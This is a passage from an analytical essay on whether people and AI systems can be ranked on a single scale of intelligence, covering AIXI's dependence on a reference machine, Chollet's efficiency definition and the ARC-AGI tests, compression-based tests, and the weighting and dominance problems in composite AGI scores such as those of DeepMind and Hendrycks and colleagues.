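
Leike and Hutter then choose a reference machine that makes AIXI keep to an arbitrary policy, such as always doing nothing. They add one environment that behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it no reward after it deviates. Suppose this environment has about 91 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 9 per cent. Deviating can then bring an expected reward of at most 0.09, since rewards never exceed 1. If doing nothing brings slightly more than 0.1, AIXI will go on doing nothing. It will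 never discover its mistake, because the added environment and the ordinary mixture look identical until it deviates.

Leike and Hutter conclude from constructions like this that the measure is "entirely subjective". A suitable choice of reference machine can bring the score of any computable policy as close as we like to the maximum, or that of AIXI to the minimum.

Excluding such machines as contrived would require a criterion for a natural one. Leike and Hutter call one of their own constructions unnatural, but they report that attempts to find such a criterion have not succeeded. Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. This helps the agent recover from bad assumptions, but we would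 still have to choose the weights in order to rank two agents.

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This comparison needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. These include perverse worlds, such as one that rewards losing at chess, and for every policy there is a world that rewards it and punishes all others. A superintelligence would therefore not dominate even a program that makes random-looking moves from a fixed list. We can say that it dominates us only if we first leave out the environments we don't care about.

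A person and a model could still take a test inspired by the measure. Researchers could fix a reference machine, generate a few hundred environments from short random programs, and give both players the same observations and rewards. This would rank the players, but only by their performance in worlds of mostly meaningless symbols. The scores would also depend on whether both players pursue the reward. Chen points out, in discussing reward-based definitions, that a person may give up points in a puzzle game to enjoy it more, whereas an AI system's designers can make it pursue only the score.

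### Skill and what it costs to acquire

A chess program's skill may come from rules its programmers wrote or from millions of practice games. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is therefore the wrong thing to measure. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience.

In a much simplified version of Chollet's formula, we calculate a learner's efficiency by dividing the skill gained by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose a person and a model both reach 80 per cent at a new game. The person had 30 units of relevant knowledge and needed 10 units of practice, so her efficiency is 80/40, or 2. The model had 300 units and needed 100, so its efficiency is 0.2. By this measure, the person is ten times as intelligent as the model. Chollet also gives more credit for tasks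 that differ more from what the learner has met before.

An earlier version of the idea appears in Legg and Hutter's collection, which includes the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter similarly point out that an agent with enough time could solve a problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which would not require much intelligence.

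Chollet gave up some universality for a more usable definition. In a passage that Chen quotes, he argues that tests should aim at "a specifically human-like form of intelligence". This gives testers a reason to choose tasks that make sense to people, but it doesn't provide units of measurement. Chollet's formal version measures knowledge and experience by the length of programs, so it again depends on the uncomputable quantity K, and it is hard to see how anybody could count the bits of knowledge that evolution and childhood have given a person.

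The definition is based on efficiency, which matters only if experience is limited, so Chen is wrong to describe it as assuming unlimited data and computing power. But Chen is right that the ranking of two learners can depend on the target score. Suppose one student reaches 90 per cent after 10 lessons and 95 per cent after 40, while another reaches 90 per cent after 20 lessons and 95 per cent after 25. The first is the more efficient learner if the target is 90, and the second if it is 95. The definition therefore needs a rule for setting the target.

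Chollet's definition also differs from the definitions of superintelligence in counting how efficiently an agent learns. A machine that had to read the entire internet before it could negotiate better than anyone else would meet Bostrom's standard in that field, despite learning very inefficiently. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) treats the quality of an agent's output and the efficiency of its learning as separate dimensions. This seems the better choice for judging whether a machine has overtaken people, because people who have to deal with a very capable machine will care more about what it can do than about how much it had to read.

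### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet could not measure how much people and machines know, so he tried to make most of their knowledge irrelevant. Each puzzle has its own rule, which makes memorised answers less useful, and solvers need only basic knowledge, such as of objects, counting and symmetry.

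Leading models can now solve nearly all of these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the foundation had already verified 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so it reflects how efficiently the player learns during the game. People can solve all the games. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at release scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in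 July.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report, gives 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that supplies such things as memory and tools. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats the resulting score as the one to use for comparisons. The other harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

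The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months is strong evidence against the view that such systems can only repeat what they have memorised, because a player that could not work out unfamiliar rules would not get far in these games. It is less certain whether the systems have become more intelligent in Chollet's sense. His definition divides skill by all the relevant knowledge and experience, including what a model acquired in training, but the test counts only what happens during the game. Developers may have built better learners, or they may have given their models much more practice on similar games beforehand. Either would raise the score, but only the first would clearly raise the efficiency, and we cannot tell from the test which happened.

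The second harness raises the same problem. If OpenAI's engineers worked out a good way of remembering a long game and built it into the software, that would be prior knowledge under Chollet's definition. Whether that knowledge belongs to the player depends on whether we are testing the model alone or the whole system.

ARC-AGI-3 lets us compare actual people and models, since both can play the same games. It is better suited to showing that a model falls short than that it is superintelligent, because a score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost no room for a higher one. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI. The games also don't test whether a player can persuade or comfort someone.

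### Prediction as the essence of intelligence

Chen compares six definitions using criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for making everyday concepts scientific. A good replacement should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful for research and simple. It need not match ordinary usage everywhere: the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists gained by excluding them. Similarly, a scientific concept of intelligence could leave out tact if that led to better scientific laws.

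| Definition | A main objection in Chen's comparison |
|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Too narrow, because the tests were made for people |
| Solving complex problems | What is complex for a person may be simple for a machine |
| Maximising reward | People and machines do not value rewards in the same way |
| Adapting to environments | Includes viruses and tardigrades |
| Learning efficiently | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
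| Predicting accurately | Includes a weather-forecasting system |

Chen prefers the last definition and tries to fix it by defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. For example, two people may both predict rain, but only the one who takes an umbrella benefits. Prediction may be spontaneous, as when someone plans a journey, or reactive, as when someone dodges a truck. The ability to benefit, which Chen calls "gainability", consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

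Chen also proposes a way to test it. A person and a machine could both do the laundry in a simulated world, with the same weather and the same forecasts. Testers would ask each when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, then measure how wet the clothes ended up. Simulated time can run fast, so the testers could repeat this often.

This contest is fairer than most, but it produces two results. If the model's forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time and the person's 80 per cent, but the person's clothes come out drier, the definition has no rule for deciding who is more intelligent. We also can't infer much about other abilities from skill at laundry without a theory that connects them.

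Chen would not accept a ranking of present-day systems anyway, because on Chen's view current AI agents lack spontaneous prediction or gainability and so cannot yet be compared fairly with people. The claim about prediction now looks doubtful. A player in ARC-AGI-3 receives no instructions and has to learn what actions do by trying them, which is hard to do well without forming expectations and revising them. Whether current agents lack gainability depends on what counts as a benefit. Chen allows that a person who sacrifices herself for her family can be acting intelligently, because she values the family's welfare. If benefits to others can count, it is not obvious why a machine that reliably achieves its user's goals should be said to lack gainability.

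### A test from the theory of randomness

Hector Zenil of King's College London wants a test of intelligence that doesn't depend on human habits. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says the ARC puzzles test whether a system behaves like a human, which "doesn't necessarily mean it's intelligent". He prefers to test compression, the ability to find a short rule that generates the data. Zenil thinks science works this way, as when astronomers collected the positions of the planets and then found laws from which they could calculate those positions.

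Zenil's team published its test in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, gave language models short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each sequence. They sorted the answers into four groups. The best answers are correct and express a real rule. "Ordinal" answers are correct but merely list the positions of the ones. "Print" answers copy out the sequence. The rest are wrong. The score is

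φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of real rules, ordinal answers and copies, and each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the answers in that group compress the sequences.

The top language model was ChatGPT-4.5. All its answers were ordinal and its δ₂ was 0.419, so it scored 0.419/10, or about 0.042. The newer ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 each scored 0.000 because all their answers were wrong. The team's own method for finding short programs scores 1.000 by design, according to the paper.

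Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret these results as a decline in basic reasoning while scores on human-centred tests improve, but the scoring suggests another explanation. A model that copies out every sequence can earn up to 0.01, so ChatGPT-5.2 scored less than a one-line program would, though it can certainly write such a program. It presumably tried to find real rules and failed, and the formula gives a higher score to copying than to a failed attempt at finding a rule. Copying is also the best anyone can do for a sequence without a pattern, and most sequences have hardly any pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

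Scores rose considerably when the team included sequences of ordinary integers. The team attributes this to memorisation, because well-known integer sequences appear in the training data. That is plausible, but it also means the size of the supposed deficit depends heavily on the kind of sequence. The interview with Zenil opens with an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, and the main logical breakthrough came from the model. Zenil answers that the newest systems are no longer pure language models, because their developers have connected them to programs that follow explicit logical rules. Even so, a test on which the newest models score exactly zero must fail to measure some of their ability to abstract.

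The test fails to rank people against models for a simpler reason, because the published ranking includes no people. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not necessarily expect people to do well, although they think people could in principle solve the tasks with unlimited time. Zenil goes further in the Nautilus interview and says superintelligence must be superhuman and flawless, so people cannot have it by definition. Comparison with an ideal of perfect prediction could show that a person and a model both fall short without showing which of them is closer. The test also still depends on a reference machine, since the team estimates complexity by running a very large set of small programs, which have to run on some particular kind of machine.

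Zenil suggests that people are perhaps better at social intelligence than at logic, but says his team wanted to test a different kind of intelligence. The paper adds that a system could do extremely well on this test or on ARC-AGI and still have no social intelligence.

### General with respect to what?

Ng defines intelligence with respect to a particular concept, rather than all abilities at once. An agent is intelligent with respect to a concept if, after seeing examples of it, the agent can produce new examples that judges cannot tell apart from the originals. For example, an agent shown paintings in a certain style would paint more in that style. Each judge scores the originals and the new work, and the agent passes if the largest difference between any judge's two scores is below a chosen tolerance.

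This allows us to rank a person and a model at a single activity, such as translation. Even pigeons can count as experts. Ng cites research in which they classified breast-cancer slides with up to 95 per cent accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. But the measure can't distinguish work that is better than the originals from work that is worse by the same amount. If judges give human translations 0.8, a machine that scores 0.95 differs from them by 0.15, and so does one that scores 0.65. Ng also notes that judges cannot verify performance much finer than their own ability to discriminate. Both problems are worst where a machine has overtaken people.

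In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that what Ng accepts for single concepts also holds for general intelligence. Calling a system general means nothing until we specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The system's generality is then its average performance over those tasks within that budget.

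Which of agents X and Y from the earlier example scores higher depends on the mix of tasks. If 90 per cent of tasks are of type A, X averages 0.83 and Y averages 0.35. If 90 per cent are of type B, X averages 0.27 and Y averages 0.75. Legg and Hutter's formula is in effect one way of weighting the tasks, and the reference machine determines the weights.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose an AGI has to succeed at 95 per cent of tasks, and a system fails at only one type, which makes up 4.9 per cent of them. If that type grows to 5.1 per cent, the system is no longer an AGI. But any sharp threshold has this effect, and if each task is scored from 0 to 1, changing 0.2 per cent of the tasks can move the system's average score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

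He also shows that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Testing is still possible, because testers do not need certainty about every possible system. If they try one system on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, they can usually estimate its success rate to within about three percentage points.

Majumdar describes "human-level" intelligence as a sociological comparison without a fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. His proposal is still the clearest of these on how to rank an actual person against an actual model. We name the person, the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring and the budget, and then compare the two average scores. An employer can do this for a particular job by sampling the tasks that come up in an ordinary month. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to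 "virtually all domains of interest", which can't be sampled this way because no ordinary month covers them.

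## Can people and machines be ranked on one scale?

An employer can test a person and a model on the tasks of one job and compare their average scores, because the job determines how much each task counts. For intelligence as a whole, there is no similar basis for deciding how much mathematics counts relative to tact. The weights would hardly matter if either the person or the model were better at everything, but AI systems tend to have jagged profiles, meaning that they are far above human level in some fields and below it in others. Which of the two ranks higher can then depend on how we combine the scores.

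### The ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the single scale in a WIRED essay, *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, but it is much worse than we are at most other things. Kelly complained that people who expect superhuman AI picture intelligence as if it were loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further up, and machines eventually louder than anyone. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

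This goes too far. In the same essay, Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which is a meaningful comparison of machines and people that could turn out to be false. His animal examples show that we can't rank some pairs of minds, but we may still be able to rank others.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case against what they call the linear model of intelligence. According to a short version of the paper on Schwitzgebel's blog, this model ranks frogs above nematode worms, cats above frogs, apes above cats and humans above apes. It ranks chess programs and self-driving cars below us, and would put an AGI about level with us and a superintelligence above us.

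Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that human-level intelligence, the middle of this ladder, is "a shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people change it whenever machines meet it. Mastery of chess, for example, once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect but stopped counting for much when computers achieved it. I think this is their weakest complaint, because the standard changed for a good reason. People who play chess at that level usually have other intellectual abilities, but chess computers turned out to have none, so we learned that chess is a poor test of a machine's intelligence.

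The charge of vagueness is more serious. Suppose we divided all cognition into types of task, gave each type a weight, scored a system on each and combined the results into one number. The system might get 3.56 on this "Model X", but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and yields a very different number. Existing tests already disagree in this way. On Zenil's compression test, some newer language models appear, in the words of Nautilus, "less smart than older models", although they do better on tests based on human abilities.

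They call the standard unprincipled because it favours what our species happens to be good at. Apes are bad at spelling but presumably have general intelligence too, so why aren't they the standard? People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in mid-air. Faulting a self-driving car for losing a chess tournament would be as unfair as judging people's echolocation by a dolphin's standard.

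Whether this matters depends on why we are comparing people and machines. If we want to know what intelligence is in general, it is a good reason not to start with human tasks. But if we want to know whether a machine could replace or outwit people, we have a principled reason to choose the tasks on which people's jobs and safety depend. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" allows for this choice, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

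They also doubt that a single capacity underlies success in different fields, citing Gardner's claim that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly. The correlations among human test scores count against this claim, but their case doesn't depend on it. Even if a single capacity explained all the correlations among people, a machine could still combine excellent mathematics with terrible judgement, and we would still need to weight those abilities to rank it.

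### Savants and strangers

The philosopher Susan Schneider has a name for machines with very uneven abilities. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls an AI a "savant system" if it far exceeds people in some ways and has significant deficits in others. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it may also invent its sources or agree with whatever the user already believes. Savant systems and superintelligences together make up what she calls hyperintelligence. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the term "savant", because of the stereotype behind it.)

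Schneider thinks that a machine with roughly human abilities may never exist. Developers would have to make their chatbots slower and more forgetful to match the ordinary human profile, and they have no reason to do that just to satisfy a definition. A savant system could instead lose its deficits one by one and become superintelligent without resembling a person.

A defender of the linear model can accept that machines and people have different strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if there were a single scale, a machine going from below us to above us would have to pass our level, but it could do so with a quite different mix of strengths, just as two hikers can reach the same height on a mountain by different paths. However, they deny that there is a well-defined level of intelligence to reach.

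They call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think like us. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Both are matters of degree. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, which is more familiar than a chatbot because, like us, it has to find food and a mate.

Systems that work differently from us can make mistakes that seem strange to us. Researchers can make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle by changing the picture in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with critics who take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that we lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments in which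 classifiers responded consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't perceive. So one bizarre failure or one excellent score, for example on an IQ test, isn't enough to judge whether a system has general intelligence.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, whose abilities can be uneven even within a single subject. In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems. Newer models may no longer make this particular mistake.

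A model's abilities can be uneven by human standards even though models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Suppose an older model is at the 80th human percentile in mathematics and the 10th in tact, and a newer one is at the 99th and the 30th. The newer model is better at both, so the two abilities are correlated across models. But both models rank much higher in mathematics than in tact, so someone who inferred their tact from their mathematics, as we might with a person, would badly overestimate it.

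*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an intelligence can be radically non-human and still be comparable with people in reasoning, planning or scientific ability. Similarly, we can compare how far a bird and an aeroplane travel in an hour without deciding which of them really flies. Comparison becomes difficult when we try to combine several such results.

### Who wins depends on the weights

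Suppose we give a person and a machine tests of mathematics, knowledge, planning and social skill, and express their scores as percentiles of the human population. The person is at the 70th percentile on all four. The machine is at the 99th in mathematics, the 99th in knowledge, the 95th in planning and the 30th in social skill. Here are four ways to combine the scores:

| Method | Person | Machine | Who is ahead |
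|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 70 | 80.75 | Machine |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) | 70 | 72.7 | Machine, barely |
| Harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals) | 70 | 62.4 | Person |
| Lowest score | 70 | 30 | Person |

Combining scores with the ordinary mean lets a strength fully make up for a weakness. The geometric mean allows this less, the harmonic mean less still, and using the lowest score as the overall score does not allow it at all.

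Even if we stick with the ordinary mean, we have to choose weights. Give social skill weight w and split the rest equally among the other three. The machine averages about 97.7 on those three, so its total is 30w + 97.7(1 − w). This falls below the person's 70 when w is greater than 27.7/67.7, or about 41 per cent. Someone who thinks social skill makes up half of intelligence should therefore rank the person higher, and someone who thinks it makes up a quarter should rank the machine higher.

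The 41 per cent threshold also depends on the unit. If ability follows a bell curve, a step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is a much larger difference in ability than a step from the 50th to the 51st. If we instead measure in standard deviations from the average, the machine's scores become 2.33, 2.33, 1.64 and −0.52, and the person's all become 0.52. The person then leads only if social skill carries more than 60 per cent of the weight.

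*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, finds the same problem in a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". A linear increase requires a scale with equal steps, and the essay argues that nobody has justified assuming one for intelligence.

The weights could come from the market. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so each field would be weighted by how much people pay for work in it. The newsletter objects that the value of a thing changes with demand even when the thing itself doesn't. If wages for negotiators doubled, a machine that was bad at negotiating would be rated less intelligent, though its abilities hadn't changed. This objection rules out using prices to measure intelligence,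 but not using them to forecast unemployment.

An actual composite score shows how much the choice of method can matter. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AGI score in 2025 that averages ten abilities based on the standard classification of human abilities, with 100 for the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 58. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with other means:

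| Model | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 |

GPT-5 fell so far because it scored zero on storing long-term memories. Fourati argues that the drop is appropriate, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest can hold back the whole system. He proposes averaging the results across the range of means from harmonic to ordinary, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24.

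The argument about bottlenecks is sound for a task that requires every ability, but the resulting scores depend heavily on how the method treats a zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and GPT-5 gets 16 only because Fourati replaces the zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, the score would be about 40. The method also gives absurd results for people. One of the ten abilities is auditory processing, so a deaf woman with full marks on the other nine would get 90 by the ordinary mean, 25 by the geometric mean and almost zero by the harmonic mean.

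The item in this score closest to social skills is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. It makes up a fifth of the marks for reasoning, which is a tenth of the total, so theory of mind counts for 2 per cent. If social skill had that weight in our example, the machine would win easily. Hendrycks and colleagues may have good reasons for the 2 per cent, but a reader who sees only the total will not know that it depends on a view about how much social skills should count.

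### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people who warn about superintelligence, don't think intelligence is a single quantity. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill us. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, they accept that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they point out that there is a clear gap between us and chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. They think a similar gap could open between us and machines, even if the machines had limitations of their own.

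Another page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't think they need a definition. In thirty years, 77 people and no chimpanzees have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so there must be some real difference between the two, whatever we call it. People made fire before they understood combustion, and a forest fire can burn people who don't understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for a phenomenon that nobody yet understands well, and they apply it to what a system can do rather than how it does it. They argue that an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have enormous effects even if we decided that it was "not truly intelligent".

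This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger disappears once we give up the single scale. It also shows that we can sometimes rank two minds without agreeing on how much each ability should count. Squirrels are better than us at remembering where they buried acorns, but we still rank humans above squirrels.

However, the comparison with chimpanzees supports less than it seems to. Nobel Prizes go to people who have had schools, libraries and laboratories, and a person raised without language or teachers would not win one. The prizes therefore partly reflect differences between human and chimpanzee societies rather than between their brains.

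We also know about the gap between people and chimpanzees from its effects, and we would like to know about a gap between people and machines before it has had any. For that we have to know which abilities produced the human advantage. If the main one was reasoning, a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but has poor social skills might be well on the way to a similar advantage. If it was the ability to learn from each other and work together in large numbers, the same machine might lack what matters most, unless it could cooperate with copies of itself without human social skills. Comparing people with chimpanzees can't tell us which ability mattered more, because people are ahead in both.

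### Better at everything

The strongest reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is dominance, which needs no weights. A machine dominates a person if it does at least as well in every field and better in at least one. Its weighted total is then higher whatever positive weights we choose, so Model X and Model Y would both rank the machine higher.

Dominance doesn't need equal steps either, only a way to tell who did better in each field. If we replace percentiles with standard deviations, or stretch any field's scale while keeping the order, the machine still leads. This reply therefore avoids most of the problems with composite scores. It also suits definitions of superintelligence such as Schneider's, on which a superintelligence outsmarts us "in every way possible", including in social skills.

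But one side doesn't dominate the other if it is worse at even one ability. In our example, the machine could improve to the 99.99th percentile in mathematics, knowledge and planning and still not dominate the person while its social skill remained at the 30th. Whenever each side is better at some ability, we can choose weights that rank either one higher.

Kelly thinks some ability will always lag, because engineers "cannot optimize every dimension" and a general-purpose machine can't do everything as well as specialised ones. Some abilities do conflict. Someone who always tries new methods, for example, has less time to perfect the old ones. But such trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources. A modern phone takes better pictures than many old cameras and calculates faster than an old pocket calculator, even though a specialised modern device could beat it at either. A machine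 can likewise dominate people without beating the best specialised machine in each field. It can also use specialised programs for some tasks, such as playing chess.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. Schneider leaves the question open but suggests emotions, consciousness and morality as areas where AI might stay deficient. Nobody has shown that AI must stay deficient in any of them.

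The result also depends on how we divide the fields. Suppose the machine improves to 75 in social skill and now dominates the person, who has 70. Its 75 might be the average of 95 for reading emotions and 55 for comforting people, while the person has 70 for both. If we count these as two fields, the machine no longer dominates. GPT-5's 70 per cent for reasoning similarly combines full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and zero for adapting to changed rules. The more finely we divide the fields, the harder it is to dominate anyone, and there is no natural place to stop dividing.

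Testing errors make this worse. If a machine is better than a person in 50 fields, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting the order wrong, the chance that at least one test wrongly shows the person ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. So a tester has to allow a few exceptions, as Bostrom does when he writes "virtually all" domains. But then she has to decide how many exceptions are too many, and whether losing at negotiation is as bad as losing at crosswords, which means choosing weights again.

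Some fields may also have no agreed score. If competent judges disagree about whether a person or a machine comforted a grieving friend better, we can't say that the machine is at least as good in that field, or therefore that it dominates. If we left the field out, we could call the machine dominant without showing that it comforts people as well as a person does.

### Comparisons that need no theory

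Without a theory of intelligence, we can still say who does better on a particular set of tasks under stated conditions. We can also say more about an uneven profile than the critics suggest. The machine in our example beats 30 per cent of people at social skill. Only 1 per cent of people beat it in mathematics, 1 per cent in knowledge and 5 per cent in planning, so at most 7 per cent beat it in any of the three. It therefore dominates at least 23 per cent of people, meaning that it beats them at social skill and at least matches them in the other three. At most 1 per cent could dominate it, because they would have to be at least as good at mathematics. We have to argue about how to weight the skills only for the other 69 per cent or more, where neither side dominates.

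Even then, people who disagree about the weights may agree on the order. If one person gives social skill 10 per cent of the weight and another gives it 35, both should rank the machine above the person with 70 on everything, whether they use percentiles or standard deviations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this kind of judgement when they grant that chess machines are narrower than us "by almost any plausible metric". Such agreement is a much better basis for a ranking than a single composite score, though it isn't proof, since another plausible metric might give a different order.

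Weights and dominance are not enough to support two kinds of claim. The first is about amounts, such as the claim that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person or that its lead has doubled. These claims need a unit of intelligence, and agreement about who ranks higher doesn't provide one. The second is about fields in which nobody has tested the machine, because weights and dominance only help us compare scores we already have.

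## How are machines compared with people in practice?

Most AI benchmarks score only machines, so anyone who wants to compare machines with people has to choose the abilities, find people, and test both the people and the machines. Google DeepMind and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have each proposed a list of abilities to compare. Two other widely quoted measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't require such a list.

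### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out DeepMind's framework, which has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and suppressing habits. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The framework defines faculties by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine that keeps track of information over time has memory even if it stores the information in a way no brain does.

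To compare a system with people, testers first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent third party should check them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty.

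The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, which avoids having to weight one faculty against another. The same problem still arises within each faculty, because someone has to combine scores for, say, negotiation and reading faces into one score for social cognition. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how to do this.

A system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties may outperform far fewer than half of people in all ten. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system can match "at least 50% of the human sample", but it may beat a different half in each faculty. Suppose people's scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5. We can then treat each of a person's scores, measured from the average, as G + E, where G is common to all ten faculties, each faculty has its own E, and all these parts are independent with the same bell-curve distribution. The person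 is below average in everything only if −G is larger than all ten Es. Since −G has the same distribution as the Es, the probability that it is the largest of the eleven is 1 in 11. So a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outperform only about 9 per cent of people in all ten. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would outperform at least 90 per cent of people in all ten, since at most 1 per cent can beat it in any one faculty.

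By the same reasoning, only 1 person in 11 is above the median in all ten faculties, and the other 91 per cent are below it in at least one. Burnell and colleagues say that a system with that profile "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". It would be more informative to ask how many people do as badly in their worst faculty as the machine does in its worst.

Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They don't think existing tests are good enough to profile real systems. Many of the good tests are public, and there are large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

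DeepMind launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data scientists, to help fill the gaps. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests in five areas, the four above and executive functions. Entries closed on April 16, and the organisers planned to announce the results on June 1. But even an excellent new test of social cognition can't produce a percentile until a representative sample of people has taken it.

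### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from CHC theory, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
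| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Fourati's recalculation, which used other kinds of mean, started from a slightly higher figure for GPT-5, 58. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the 57 is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

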